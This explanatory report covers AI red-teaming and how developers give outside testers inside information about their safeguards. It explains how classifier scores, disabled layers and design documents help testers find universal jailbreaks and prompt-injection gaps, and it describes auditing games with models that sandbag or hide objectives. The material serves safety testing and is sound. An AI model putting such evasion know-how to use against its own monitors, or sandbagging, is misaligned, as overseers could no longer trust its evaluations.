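# Outside attacks and inside information in AI red-teaming: how testers and system owners divide the work

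## What are outside attack methods and inside information?

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The attackers often come from outside the company that runs the system, and they see much less of it than the company does. For example, a chatbot may be protected by a classifier, a separate model that scores inputs or outputs as harmful and can block them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares classifiers to email spam filters. Suppose the classifier gives scores from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A tester tries three wordings of a forbidden request and gets three identical refusals. The owner's log shows scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.53. The third wording nearly got through, but the tester can't see that and may well drop it.

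Those scores are inside information, meaning non-public facts, tools or settings that the owner can give a tester and that a real attacker would normally lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving classifier scores, design documents and unprotected versions of its models to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On the same day, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reported a similar arrangement, in which AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. AISI confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

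### Attacks and safeguards

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The name was later used in American Cold War simulations and then in computer security, where the US National Security Agency in the 1980s had independent teams play the attacker against classified systems.

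In AI, people still disagree about what counts as red-teaming. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, defined it as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's help. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) quote that definition in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* and count a company's own staff among the possible red-teamers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, excludes them in *AI Red Teaming* by defining the practice as evaluation by a third party. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses the term only for stress tests of specific safeguards and treats expert probing of what a model can do, by a biologist for example, as a separate exercise.

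Developers protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, and real-time classifiers can block what the model would have let through. Anthropic's safeguards plan also uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Usage monitoring and account bans add further layers. Some customers can be exempted from the classifier restrictions, so deciding who gets an exemption is part of the defence too. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single attacks that make a model answer a wide range of forbidden requests. An outside tester who gets a refusal often can't tell which layer produced it.

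An outside attack method is any way of attacking a system that needs only what an ordinary user can see. The attacker may be a person at a keyboard or an attack engine, a program that generates attacks automatically. A typical engine starts with known attacks, produces variations, sends them to the system, grades the replies (often with another model) and uses the grades to decide what to try next. Ahmad and colleagues also describe a mixed method in which people write the first prompts and a program generates many more from them. Competitions bring in more people and more varied attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses one in which participants competed to invent new attacks on models and their defences.

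### Who can see what

People usually describe access in three levels. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access shows some of the internals, and white-box access lets the tester see and change everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes classifier responses as grey-box access, along with the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words and permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. So the tester who learns about the 0.53 has moved from black-box to grey-box access without seeing inside the chatbot's own model.

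Much useful information is not in the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for things like source code, training data and the results of the company's internal evaluations. A tester could have many of these and still have only black-box access to the model, or could have the weights without knowing what the company's own staff had already found.

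The model developer trains the model, and the operator, which may be a different company, builds a product on it. The tester attacks the model or product, and may be a hired security firm, a government institute or an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within an AI company with some of the access its staff have. The "system owner" is the developer or the operator, whichever controls the system being tested.

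A system's owner may not have all the inside information about it. For example, a bank might build a customer-service assistant on a model it rents. The bank writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a customer types anything), chooses the documents the assistant can search, connects it to the account software and keeps the logs. But the bank did not train the model, and it may not know how the developer's classifiers work or what would make the developer suspend an account. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, gives a firm deploying someone else's model as its standard example of grey-box access. The firm has the logs, prompts and tool records but lacks the weights and the training data.

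That is a different sense of "grey-box" from the one in *Expanding External Access*. A tester who gets classifier scores from the developer and one who gets system prompts from the bank both count as grey-box, yet they may have no information in common. Even the operator's information may be incomplete. In *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, the security firm LevelBlue asks its clients for architecture diagrams, tool definitions and system prompts "where available". If the assistant refuses an attack because of something on the developer's side, the bank may know as little about the cause as the tester does. The developer, in turn, may not know that the bank has given the assistant a tool for changing customers' addresses.

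### What bank testing worked out first

The same problem arose earlier in computer security. Penetration testers, who are authorised to try to break into a computer system, also describe their tests as black-, grey- or white-box, depending on how much the client tells them. The argument for telling them a lot goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its whole design, so long as the key remains secret. If a defence works only while attackers don't know about it, one leak can undo it, and a test that keeps this information from the testers won't reveal the weakness.

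Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, is a little awkward to apply to AI safeguards. A cipher key is a small secret that its owner can quickly replace. A classifier has weights, a threshold and training examples, any of which might help an attacker, and it isn't obvious which of them count as the design and which as the key. Still, the principle is a reason to test at least once on the assumption that the attacker knows how the safeguards work.

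The most developed rules for giving attackers controlled help come from finance. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the firm's defenders (the blue team) do not. A separate provider gathers intelligence on likely attackers, and the testers (the red team) then have at least twelve weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags.

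Twelve weeks is short compared with the months that a criminal group or a foreign state can spend, and testers must also stay within the law. The current text, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), therefore lets the firm volunteer information about the people, processes and systems in a scenario, which turns a black-box test into a grey-box one. The firm decides how much to share. The ECB says that in its experience firms gain more from a test when they give more relevant information, but it offers no figures. The framework limits what the firm may tell the intelligence provider to information that "could have been obtained by an advanced attacker with more time" and no moral or legal constraints.

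Testers who get stuck may also receive a leg-up, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines as "assistance or information provided by the control team to the testers". The regulation sets binding technical standards for what EU law calls threat-led penetration testing. The control team may give a leg-up only when the testers have no other sensible way to continue a stalled attack, for instance because they are running short of time.

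Say the red team spends a month trying to get into a bank through its staff's email, and the defenders stop every attempt. If the test ended there, nobody would learn whether the payment system behind the email would have held. With a leg-up, the control team gives the testers an ordinary employee's login, and the attack resumes from that point. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the parties agree most of this beforehand, and the testers' plan lists the leg-ups they may need, who will grant each one and by what deadline. The firm logs the help it gives so that readers of the results can tell what the testers achieved without it. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide by the security company mnemonic, advises giving the smallest leg-up that will work.

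AI developers do something similar. While UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the company switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others, and it disabled the system that bans accounts. Both count as access leg-ups in TIBER-EU's terms. The information OpenAI shared is harder to fit under the ECB's limit, because OpenAI says real-world attackers would not have the tools, design details and conditions that UK AISI had.

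### Where AI differs from ordinary software

An input that crashes a conventional program will generally crash it again if the version and settings are the same. Language models commonly pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community of security practitioners, therefore tells testers to run each test several times and, for AI agents, to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

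A short test can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about a 95% chance in three hundred. Even a hundred failures in a row are still just about compatible with a true success rate of 3%. Strong attacks can fail too. CAISI found a way to take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, but the complete attack worked about half the time, so a tester who tried it once had about an even chance of seeing it fail. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

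Fixes are less dependable as well. UK AISI's work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI's responses ranged from engineering changes in the product to further training of its classifiers. An engineering change can close a hole much as an ordinary patch does. Further training is less predictable, because a classifier learns a pattern from examples and nobody can say beforehand how far beyond those examples the pattern will hold. The classifier may stop the reported attack but miss a similar one. This seems to be why Anthropic, when government testers reported a universal jailbreak, rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic published no attack rates from before and after the change, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it worked.

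It can also be hard to tell whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. In a bank test, the red team either reaches the flag or doesn't, but a chatbot's answer may be partly harmful, or it may sound harmful and be wrong. Someone has to grade it against a policy that may not be fully public. Anthropic told its government testers which specific requests it prohibits and what criteria it uses to evaluate answers. It also gave them helpful-only models (versions without the trained refusals) to make the scoring of harmful outputs more precise.

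So inside information could help a tester choose where to look, recognise a near miss and judge a result without the owner choosing the attacks. This report examines the proposal that testers should use inside information to direct and deepen outside attacks while still choosing the attacks themselves. In the chatbot case, the tester would first work without inside information and record what gets through, then receive the scores, notice the 0.53 and decide what to do about it. Bank testing already has a version of this rule. Under the EU regulation, the testers write the attack plan and the control team and the supervising authority approve it. Under the ECB's guidance, the testers should also keep some freedom to improvise beyond the plan. If the bank wrote the plan instead, the test would tend to cover the failures its own staff had already imagined.

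## What does each kind of inside information do for a tester?

In the chatbot example, the score of 0.53 showed the tester how close a refused request had come to getting through. A design document can help testers choose where to attack, and an unprotected copy of the model can show them what the safeguards are holding back. So a company's statement that it gave testers "deep access" isn't very informative unless the company also lists what it handed over.

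### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four co-authors, divides what a company can give outside testers into model access, information about the model, and time. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, but nearly all of its categories also apply to tests of safeguards.

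The paper divides model access into the black-, grey- and white-box levels described earlier. Testers with deeper access can use more techniques and be more confident in their results, but they can also more easily copy or steal something. For instance, someone who sees the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words may be able to work out parts of its architecture.

The black-box level includes helpful-only models, the model's raw written reasoning and the ability to switch classifiers on and off, presumably because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. Testers in a "black-box" test may therefore have a good deal of help that no customer could get.

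The information falls into four groups: training data, deployment settings, the company's own evaluations, and safety mitigations. For each group, the paper describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For safety mitigations, minimal disclosure is little more than a list of the safeguards. Substantial disclosure adds how accurate the classifiers are and how the filters work, and comprehensive disclosure gives testers direct access to the classifiers and the data behind the model's refusals. With each higher level of disclosure, testers can interpret their results better, but a leak would do more damage.

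Most of this information falls under what Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) named "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that it helps auditors design tests, gives them clues about likely problems and lets them trace a problem to its source. It can also save a lot of work, because an auditor who wants to train the model further can reuse the developer's settings, which may have taken weeks or months to find.

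Google took a different view in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may have been right about source code, which is probably a poor place to look for a jailbreak, but the argument doesn't easily extend to a list of flaws that the company's own staff have already found. Casper is also an author of *Expanding External Access*, so the agreement between the two papers counts for a little less.

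The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In one to three weeks, testers can run the tools they already have and find the obvious flaws, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that customers get a different version from the one the testers studied.

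Time also affects how useful the other inside information is, since testers with one week may not finish reading a large set of documents. Deeper model access can partly make up for a short test, because some measurements then need fewer samples. But one resource can't always make up for the lack of another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for a tester who has the complete training data.

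The paper combines all this into three access levels, which its authors offer as a reading of the EU code's word "appropriate".

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | System prompt; list, design and accuracy of safeguards; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
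| AL2 | Also train it on their own data, change how it picks words, and see next-word probabilities and classifier responses | Also tool configurations and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also see and change its internals and test the classifiers directly | Also full internal test reports, filter thresholds and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

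AL1 is supposed to be the minimum, but a one-week test falls well short of it. The paper relies on public information about what companies provide and acknowledges that actual practice may differ. It also seems inconsistent about filter thresholds, such as the chatbot's 0.5, which it lists under substantial disclosure in one place and reserves for AL3 in another.

### Documents that show where to look

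Each access level combines several kinds of inside information. A tester who can get only some of them needs to know what each one is useful for.

A safeguard design document shows which layers exist and how they connect, so a tester can check which routes through the system each layer covers. For example, a chatbot's output classifier might check everything in the chat window but not be connected to the files the chatbot can create. A tester with the document could spot that gap in an afternoon instead of spending days rewording requests in the chat window. Anthropic says that documents of this kind saved its government testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI credits UK AISI with turning insights about system design into attacks.

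The document may also list safeguards that a tester would hardly notice from outside. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from using it; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. Someone typing into a chat window mostly encounters system safeguards and can't easily learn whether a banned user can come back or how quickly the company repairs a broken classifier.

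The content policy is more basic because it defines what counts as a successful attack. UK AISI recommends turning usage rules into testable requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, along with a statement of which attackers the developer has in mind. A list of forbidden requests defines success even more precisely. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so both sides could agree on whether a jailbreak was universal.

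Testers who use the owner's list may also adopt the owner's idea of harm. If the people who wrote the policy forgot a dangerous kind of request, a test based only on that policy will miss it too. Testers should probably be free to add their own requests and report those results separately.

A list of known vulnerabilities saves the tester from finding the same flaws again and lets them check the repairs. If the developer has retrained a classifier to stop certain attacks, a tester with the list can try close variants of each, while a tester who sees only the current system can't tell which attacks those were. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that auditors who know what a company has covered in its internal evaluations can spend their time on what it hasn't.

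### Feedback during the search

Documents are most useful before an attack begins. Classifier scores help during the attack, because the tester can learn from failed attempts.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real safeguard. Take a lock with five settings, each with ten options, of which one is right. If the lock shows only whether the whole combination is correct, the tester may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 combinations. Now put a light beside each setting that comes on when that setting is right. The tester can work through the settings one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and will need no more than 5 × 10 = 50. The options used to multiply and now they only add. (A tester who changes all five settings at once and reads all five lights needs just ten tries.)

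A classifier gives one number instead of five lights, so it is more like a lock that shows how many of its settings are right. The tester can still open this lock in fewer than 50 tries by changing one setting at a time and keeping the changes that raise the count.

Real attacks have no fixed set of options, and a change that improves one wording may ruin another. Scores can also mislead. A request may score lower because the tester has disguised it better or because it is no longer harmful, and the score alone doesn't show which. Before relying on the 0.53, the tester in the chatbot example would want to know whether the third wording could have produced anything dangerous. Anthropic says that access to scores let its government testers refine their attacks and target their exploration better, but it doesn't estimate how much time this saved.

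A classifier's score shows how suspicious a request looked, but not why. OpenAI let UK AISI see the chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) that its monitoring models write before reaching a verdict, which is more informative than a score. If a monitor has misunderstood a request or overlooked part of a conversation, the tester may be able to see the mistake and build the next test around it. The developer also gets a better idea of what to fix.

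However, the monitor's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its verdict. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made them. The problem may be smaller for a chain of thought, because it comes before the verdict. If the reasoning attributes a block to one phrase, testers can check by removing the phrase and seeing whether the verdict changes.

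### Switching off one layer at a time

The owner can help a tester work out which safeguard produced a refusal by switching the safeguards off one at a time. Suppose a chatbot has an input classifier, a model trained to refuse harmful requests and an output classifier, and it refuses a tester's request. The owner switches off the input classifier, and the tester sends the same request again. This time the model writes a harmful answer, and the output classifier blocks it. The tester has learned that the model's own refusals failed and that only the two classifiers were blocking the request.

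Casper and colleagues say that engineers routinely study the parts of a system separately, and they object that black-box access makes this impossible for input and output filters. Under the definitions in *Expanding External Access*, a black-box tester can at least switch the filters off. The two papers disagree only about what "black-box" means, but that is a good reason for test reports to list what the testers could switch off instead of relying on labels such as "black-box".

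Testers may also have to test one layer at a time because, as UK AISI observes, it is often hard to evaluate all the safeguards at once. But single-layer results alone don't show how many attacks would get past all the layers. Suppose two classifiers each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if they fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% do.

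A tester can narrow this down by running the same attacks against each layer, but some faults lie in the connections between layers. OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful. UK AISI found configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which OpenAI then fixed. Testing only the classifiers would probably have missed these faults.

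An account ban ends the test, so the tester learns that the ban works but not what the remaining safeguards would have done. If the owner disables bans but keeps counting the moderation flags that would lead to one, the tester can continue and still estimate when a ban would have come. Near the end of UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, developing universal attacks took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried the same thing, and that a ban would eventually follow. It didn't publish how many flags the attacks set off or how many lead to a ban, so outsiders can't check how well supported that conclusion is.

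### "Could not" and "would not"

A model that fails to help with a cyberattack may lack the skill or may be refusing to use it. Testers need to know which, and the most direct way to find out is to test a helpful-only model.

Suppose testers give the same 100 dangerous tasks to the released model and its helpful-only version, and the released model completes two. If the helpful-only version completes 60, the safeguards are blocking a real capability and a jailbreak would be serious. If it completes three, there is little to block, and a jailbreak would matter far less for these tasks. Testers with access only to the released model couldn't tell these two cases apart.

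OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in cybersecurity and biology have compared models with and without safeguards in this way. OpenAI also asked biology specialists to take a helpful-only model through scenarios of their own and judge how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Anthropic says it gave government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. This also gives testers richer feedback, because they don't have to beat every layer at the first attempt.

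Failure on a helpful-only model still doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because the result depends on how much effort the testers allow. According to OpenAI, when UK AISI raised the budget in one cyber evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. A careful report would say that the model failed with a particular budget and set of tools. The comparison itself is also open to some doubt, because OpenAI produces helpful-only models through additional training, which might change more than their willingness to answer.

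A model that shows signs of recognising a test may also be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A helpful-only model might answer every question and still do this. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's own chain of thought, not the monitor's. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or cancel its release. The model still answered correctly, and Apollo would have learned only this reassuring result from the answers alone. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples that it had recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison condition.

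A dishonest tester could use an unprotected model for a real attack. After incidents in outside cyber tests, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards.

### Inside the model

Even limited access to a model's internals can make testing faster. A tester who can see next-word probabilities may be able to tell from a single query that the model has about a 1% chance of starting to comply, instead of sending hundreds of queries to catch an attack that works one time in a hundred.

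With the weights, testers can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. They can use these to move the input towards a failure instead of trying changes at random. This works very well on systems that classify images. Text is harder, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way the brightness of a pixel can. Casper and colleagues list several gradient methods for language models, but say that some of the most effective attacks come from people writing prompts, or from programs that people guide. They recommend using both kinds of attack, since automated white-box attacks often look like gibberish that a person would never think of trying.

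Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is difficult to get from questions and answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals for weeks and still be unsure about the questions they hadn't tested. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was talking to, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics.

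Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, lets a tester find out which abilities the safety training has hidden and how easily they come back. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model, or when the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can.

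Sources disagree about how deep fine-tuning access is. Casper and colleagues limit fine-tuning to white-box testers and those who can run anything on a model without copying its weights. *Expanding External Access* counts fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, put comparisons of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning at the lighter end of grey-box access.

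Access may not help much if the tester lacks the equipment to use it. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks, asked for criticism, and changed the final procedure in response. The assessors could find weaknesses in OpenAI's experiment, but they did not run their own.

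Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. According to *Expanding External Access*, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January 2026.

### Products built on a model

For a product such as the bank's customer-service assistant, the most useful inside information may come from the operator. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to start by mapping the assistant's tools, its data sources and every place where text can enter from outside.

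The system prompt shows a tester which rules the assistant has only as instructions. For example, it may tell the assistant to change an address only for the customer who is logged in. If no other software enforces that rule, an attacker who persuades the model to ignore it can change another customer's address. OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls that exist only in a system prompt offer no enforcement against prompt injection, an attack that puts new instructions into text the model reads. The system prompt can also help a tester explain a refusal, since the operator may have forbidden a topic that the model would otherwise discuss.

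With a list of tool permissions, the tester can leave out the model and send a request to change another customer's address directly to the account software. If the software rejects the request, it should also reject the same request from a hijacked assistant, so a jailbreak would gain the attacker little by that route. If the software accepts it, the bank has a serious problem that extra refusal training won't reliably solve.

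The documents that the assistant can search need similar treatment, so the tester can query the search index with different customers' credentials and see which documents it returns. OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure if the index returns a document that the customer has no right to see, even if the model does not use it, because the data has already left the protected area.

Knowing the sources also helps with tests for hidden instructions in documents. The tester adds a test document the same way real documents are added, confirms that the search finds it, and then looks at what the assistant does. Without that check, a harmless answer may only mean that the assistant never received the document.

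## Do testers with inside information find more?

OpenAI and Anthropic say that inside information helped government testers find flaws in their safeguards. They are probably right, but neither company has published a comparison with a similar team that lacked the information, so it's hard to tell how much the information helped. Researchers have run controlled comparisons, but mostly on the different problem of finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden inside a model. In some of those experiments extra access helped a lot, and in others it misled the testers.

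### OpenAI and UK AISI

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of access that the testers had:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
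- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations
- test settings with selected protections and enforcement measures switched off

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, a public document on the product's risks and safeguards, describes the defenses the testers faced. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and added two automatic checks. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower monitoring model determines whether the user may see it. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to detect. OpenAI therefore already knew that the monitor missed some content, but it needed to learn whether an attacker could make the safeguards fail reliably, as a universal jailbreak does.

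UK AISI attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the testers' findings.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to the engineering changes and classifier training described earlier, and others exposed mistakes in how OpenAI had implemented its policy enforcement. The testers also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring models, partly by hand and partly with automated attacks. OpenAI used them to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. If it used the same jailbreaks for both purposes, a better score would show that those attacks had stopped working, but not that new ones would fail.

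OpenAI says UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the access helped its evaluations but gives no findings or figures. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that it is unclear how hard it would be to find new vulnerabilities now that OpenAI has fixed the ones testers reported. OpenAI partly answers this by saying that universal attacks required sophisticated techniques by the end of the work.

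The collaboration seems to have continued, since OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards.

### Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI

Anthropic's work with two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, started as consultations and grew into continuous testing over about a year. Each body tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They tested before release and kept finding vulnerabilities afterwards.

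Besides the classifier scores, design documents, content rules and range of models described earlier, Anthropic gave the testers safeguard prototypes, a record of known vulnerabilities and internal safeguard reports. During critical phases, the teams were in contact every day. This list overlaps with OpenAI's, but OpenAI does not mention classifier scores and Anthropic does not mention a monitor's chain of thought. It is difficult to tell from the two accounts whether the scores or the chain of thought was more useful.

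Anthropic reports that early classifiers were vulnerable to prompt injection. Others missed harmful content that the testers had disguised, and some of the disguises worked as universal jailbreaks. The testers also built an automated system that improves attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one.

One finding, a universal jailbreak that escaped Anthropic's standard detection methods, had much larger consequences than the others because it led the company to rebuild its safeguard architecture. The number of vulnerabilities found therefore isn't a very good measure of a test. A tester who reports ten small gaps in a classifier may have contributed less than one who shows that the whole design has a blind spot.

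Anthropic says some of the disguises were tailored to its defences. This is perhaps the best hint in either account that inside information mattered, because it's easier to tailor an attack to a defence after reading its design. But a patient outsider can also learn a lot about a defence by trial and error, and Anthropic doesn't say which documents or scores led to which attack.

### What the companies' accounts leave open

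Both accounts come from the companies whose safeguards the testers attacked, and these companies chose what to publish. That is a reason for some caution, although the companies did admit to serious flaws.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. UK AISI's testers had specialist skills, months of time, regular conversations with OpenAI's engineers and a large amount of inside information. Any of these could explain a good result. The inside information added little if the same team would have found ten of the dozen or so vulnerabilities just by using the product, but it was responsible for most of the findings if the team would have found only two. OpenAI's account is compatible with both.

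OpenAI says the access let UK AISI find certain failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. VentureBeat, a technology news site, went further in its report on ChatGPT Agent. It said red teams had exposed seven universal exploits and credited UK AISI's access with the real breakthrough. Neither measured how much difference the access made.

OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red-teamers, whom it describes as having doctorates relevant to biosafety, to look for universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent. They are an imperfect comparison group for UK AISI's team, which also included specialists in attacking AI systems. If UK AISI found more, either its skills or its access could explain the difference.

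A fair comparison would give similar testers the same amount of time on the same system and vary only what they could see. The researchers would also need to know which flaws the system had. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a commercial product, so researchers have turned to models in which they planted the flaw themselves.

### Games with a planted flaw

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, many at Anthropic, set the pattern for these experiments. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams, which didn't know what it was, investigated the model with different kinds of access. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored instead of doing the work properly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found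 the objective.

In its summary of that game, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) says that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while methods that examine its internal activity could recover the objective. This suggests that deeper access helps, but the game had only four teams and one hidden objective, so it is hard to separate the effect of a team's access from the skill of its members.

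UK AISI then helped to run a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The builders prepared five models, and the auditors had to work out which ones were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Each side had three or four people. Two of the models imitated a weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the builders had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, hoping the auditors would suspect them.

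The auditors had the models' weights from the start. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, question the models and use probes, which are simple classifiers that test a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but no feedback on their earlier results. The table gives their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

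| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training access | Estimate with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the auditors were right about only one model, Oak. They suspected all three innocent models and recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one fit to deploy. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They had some reason not to, because the double negatives also set off the probes.

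Training access helped the auditors detect that Cedar was holding back, because it performed much better after training on a single correct example of a task. They also became less suspicious of Maple. But they abandoned their earlier, correct judgment of Oak. Oak held back only on hacking challenges, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on one. They finished with two correct answers out of five, which the paper describes as worse than chance.

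Later analysis suggested that with more time the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. But some false alarms would have been hard to avoid, because training also improved the scores of innocent models. *Expanding External Access* predicts that more access, including more time and resources, could reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. In this game the auditors had the complete weights of every model and still accused two innocent ones at the end.

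The result shouldn't be taken as a general detection rate, because there was only one team of auditors and part of its improvement could have come from the extra 80 hours. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors mostly succeeded just by questioning the models and reading transcripts, so the value of deeper access probably depends on how well the flaw is hidden. Taylor and colleagues also found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but a rise in scores didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

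### Repeating the game with AI auditors

Human auditors are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

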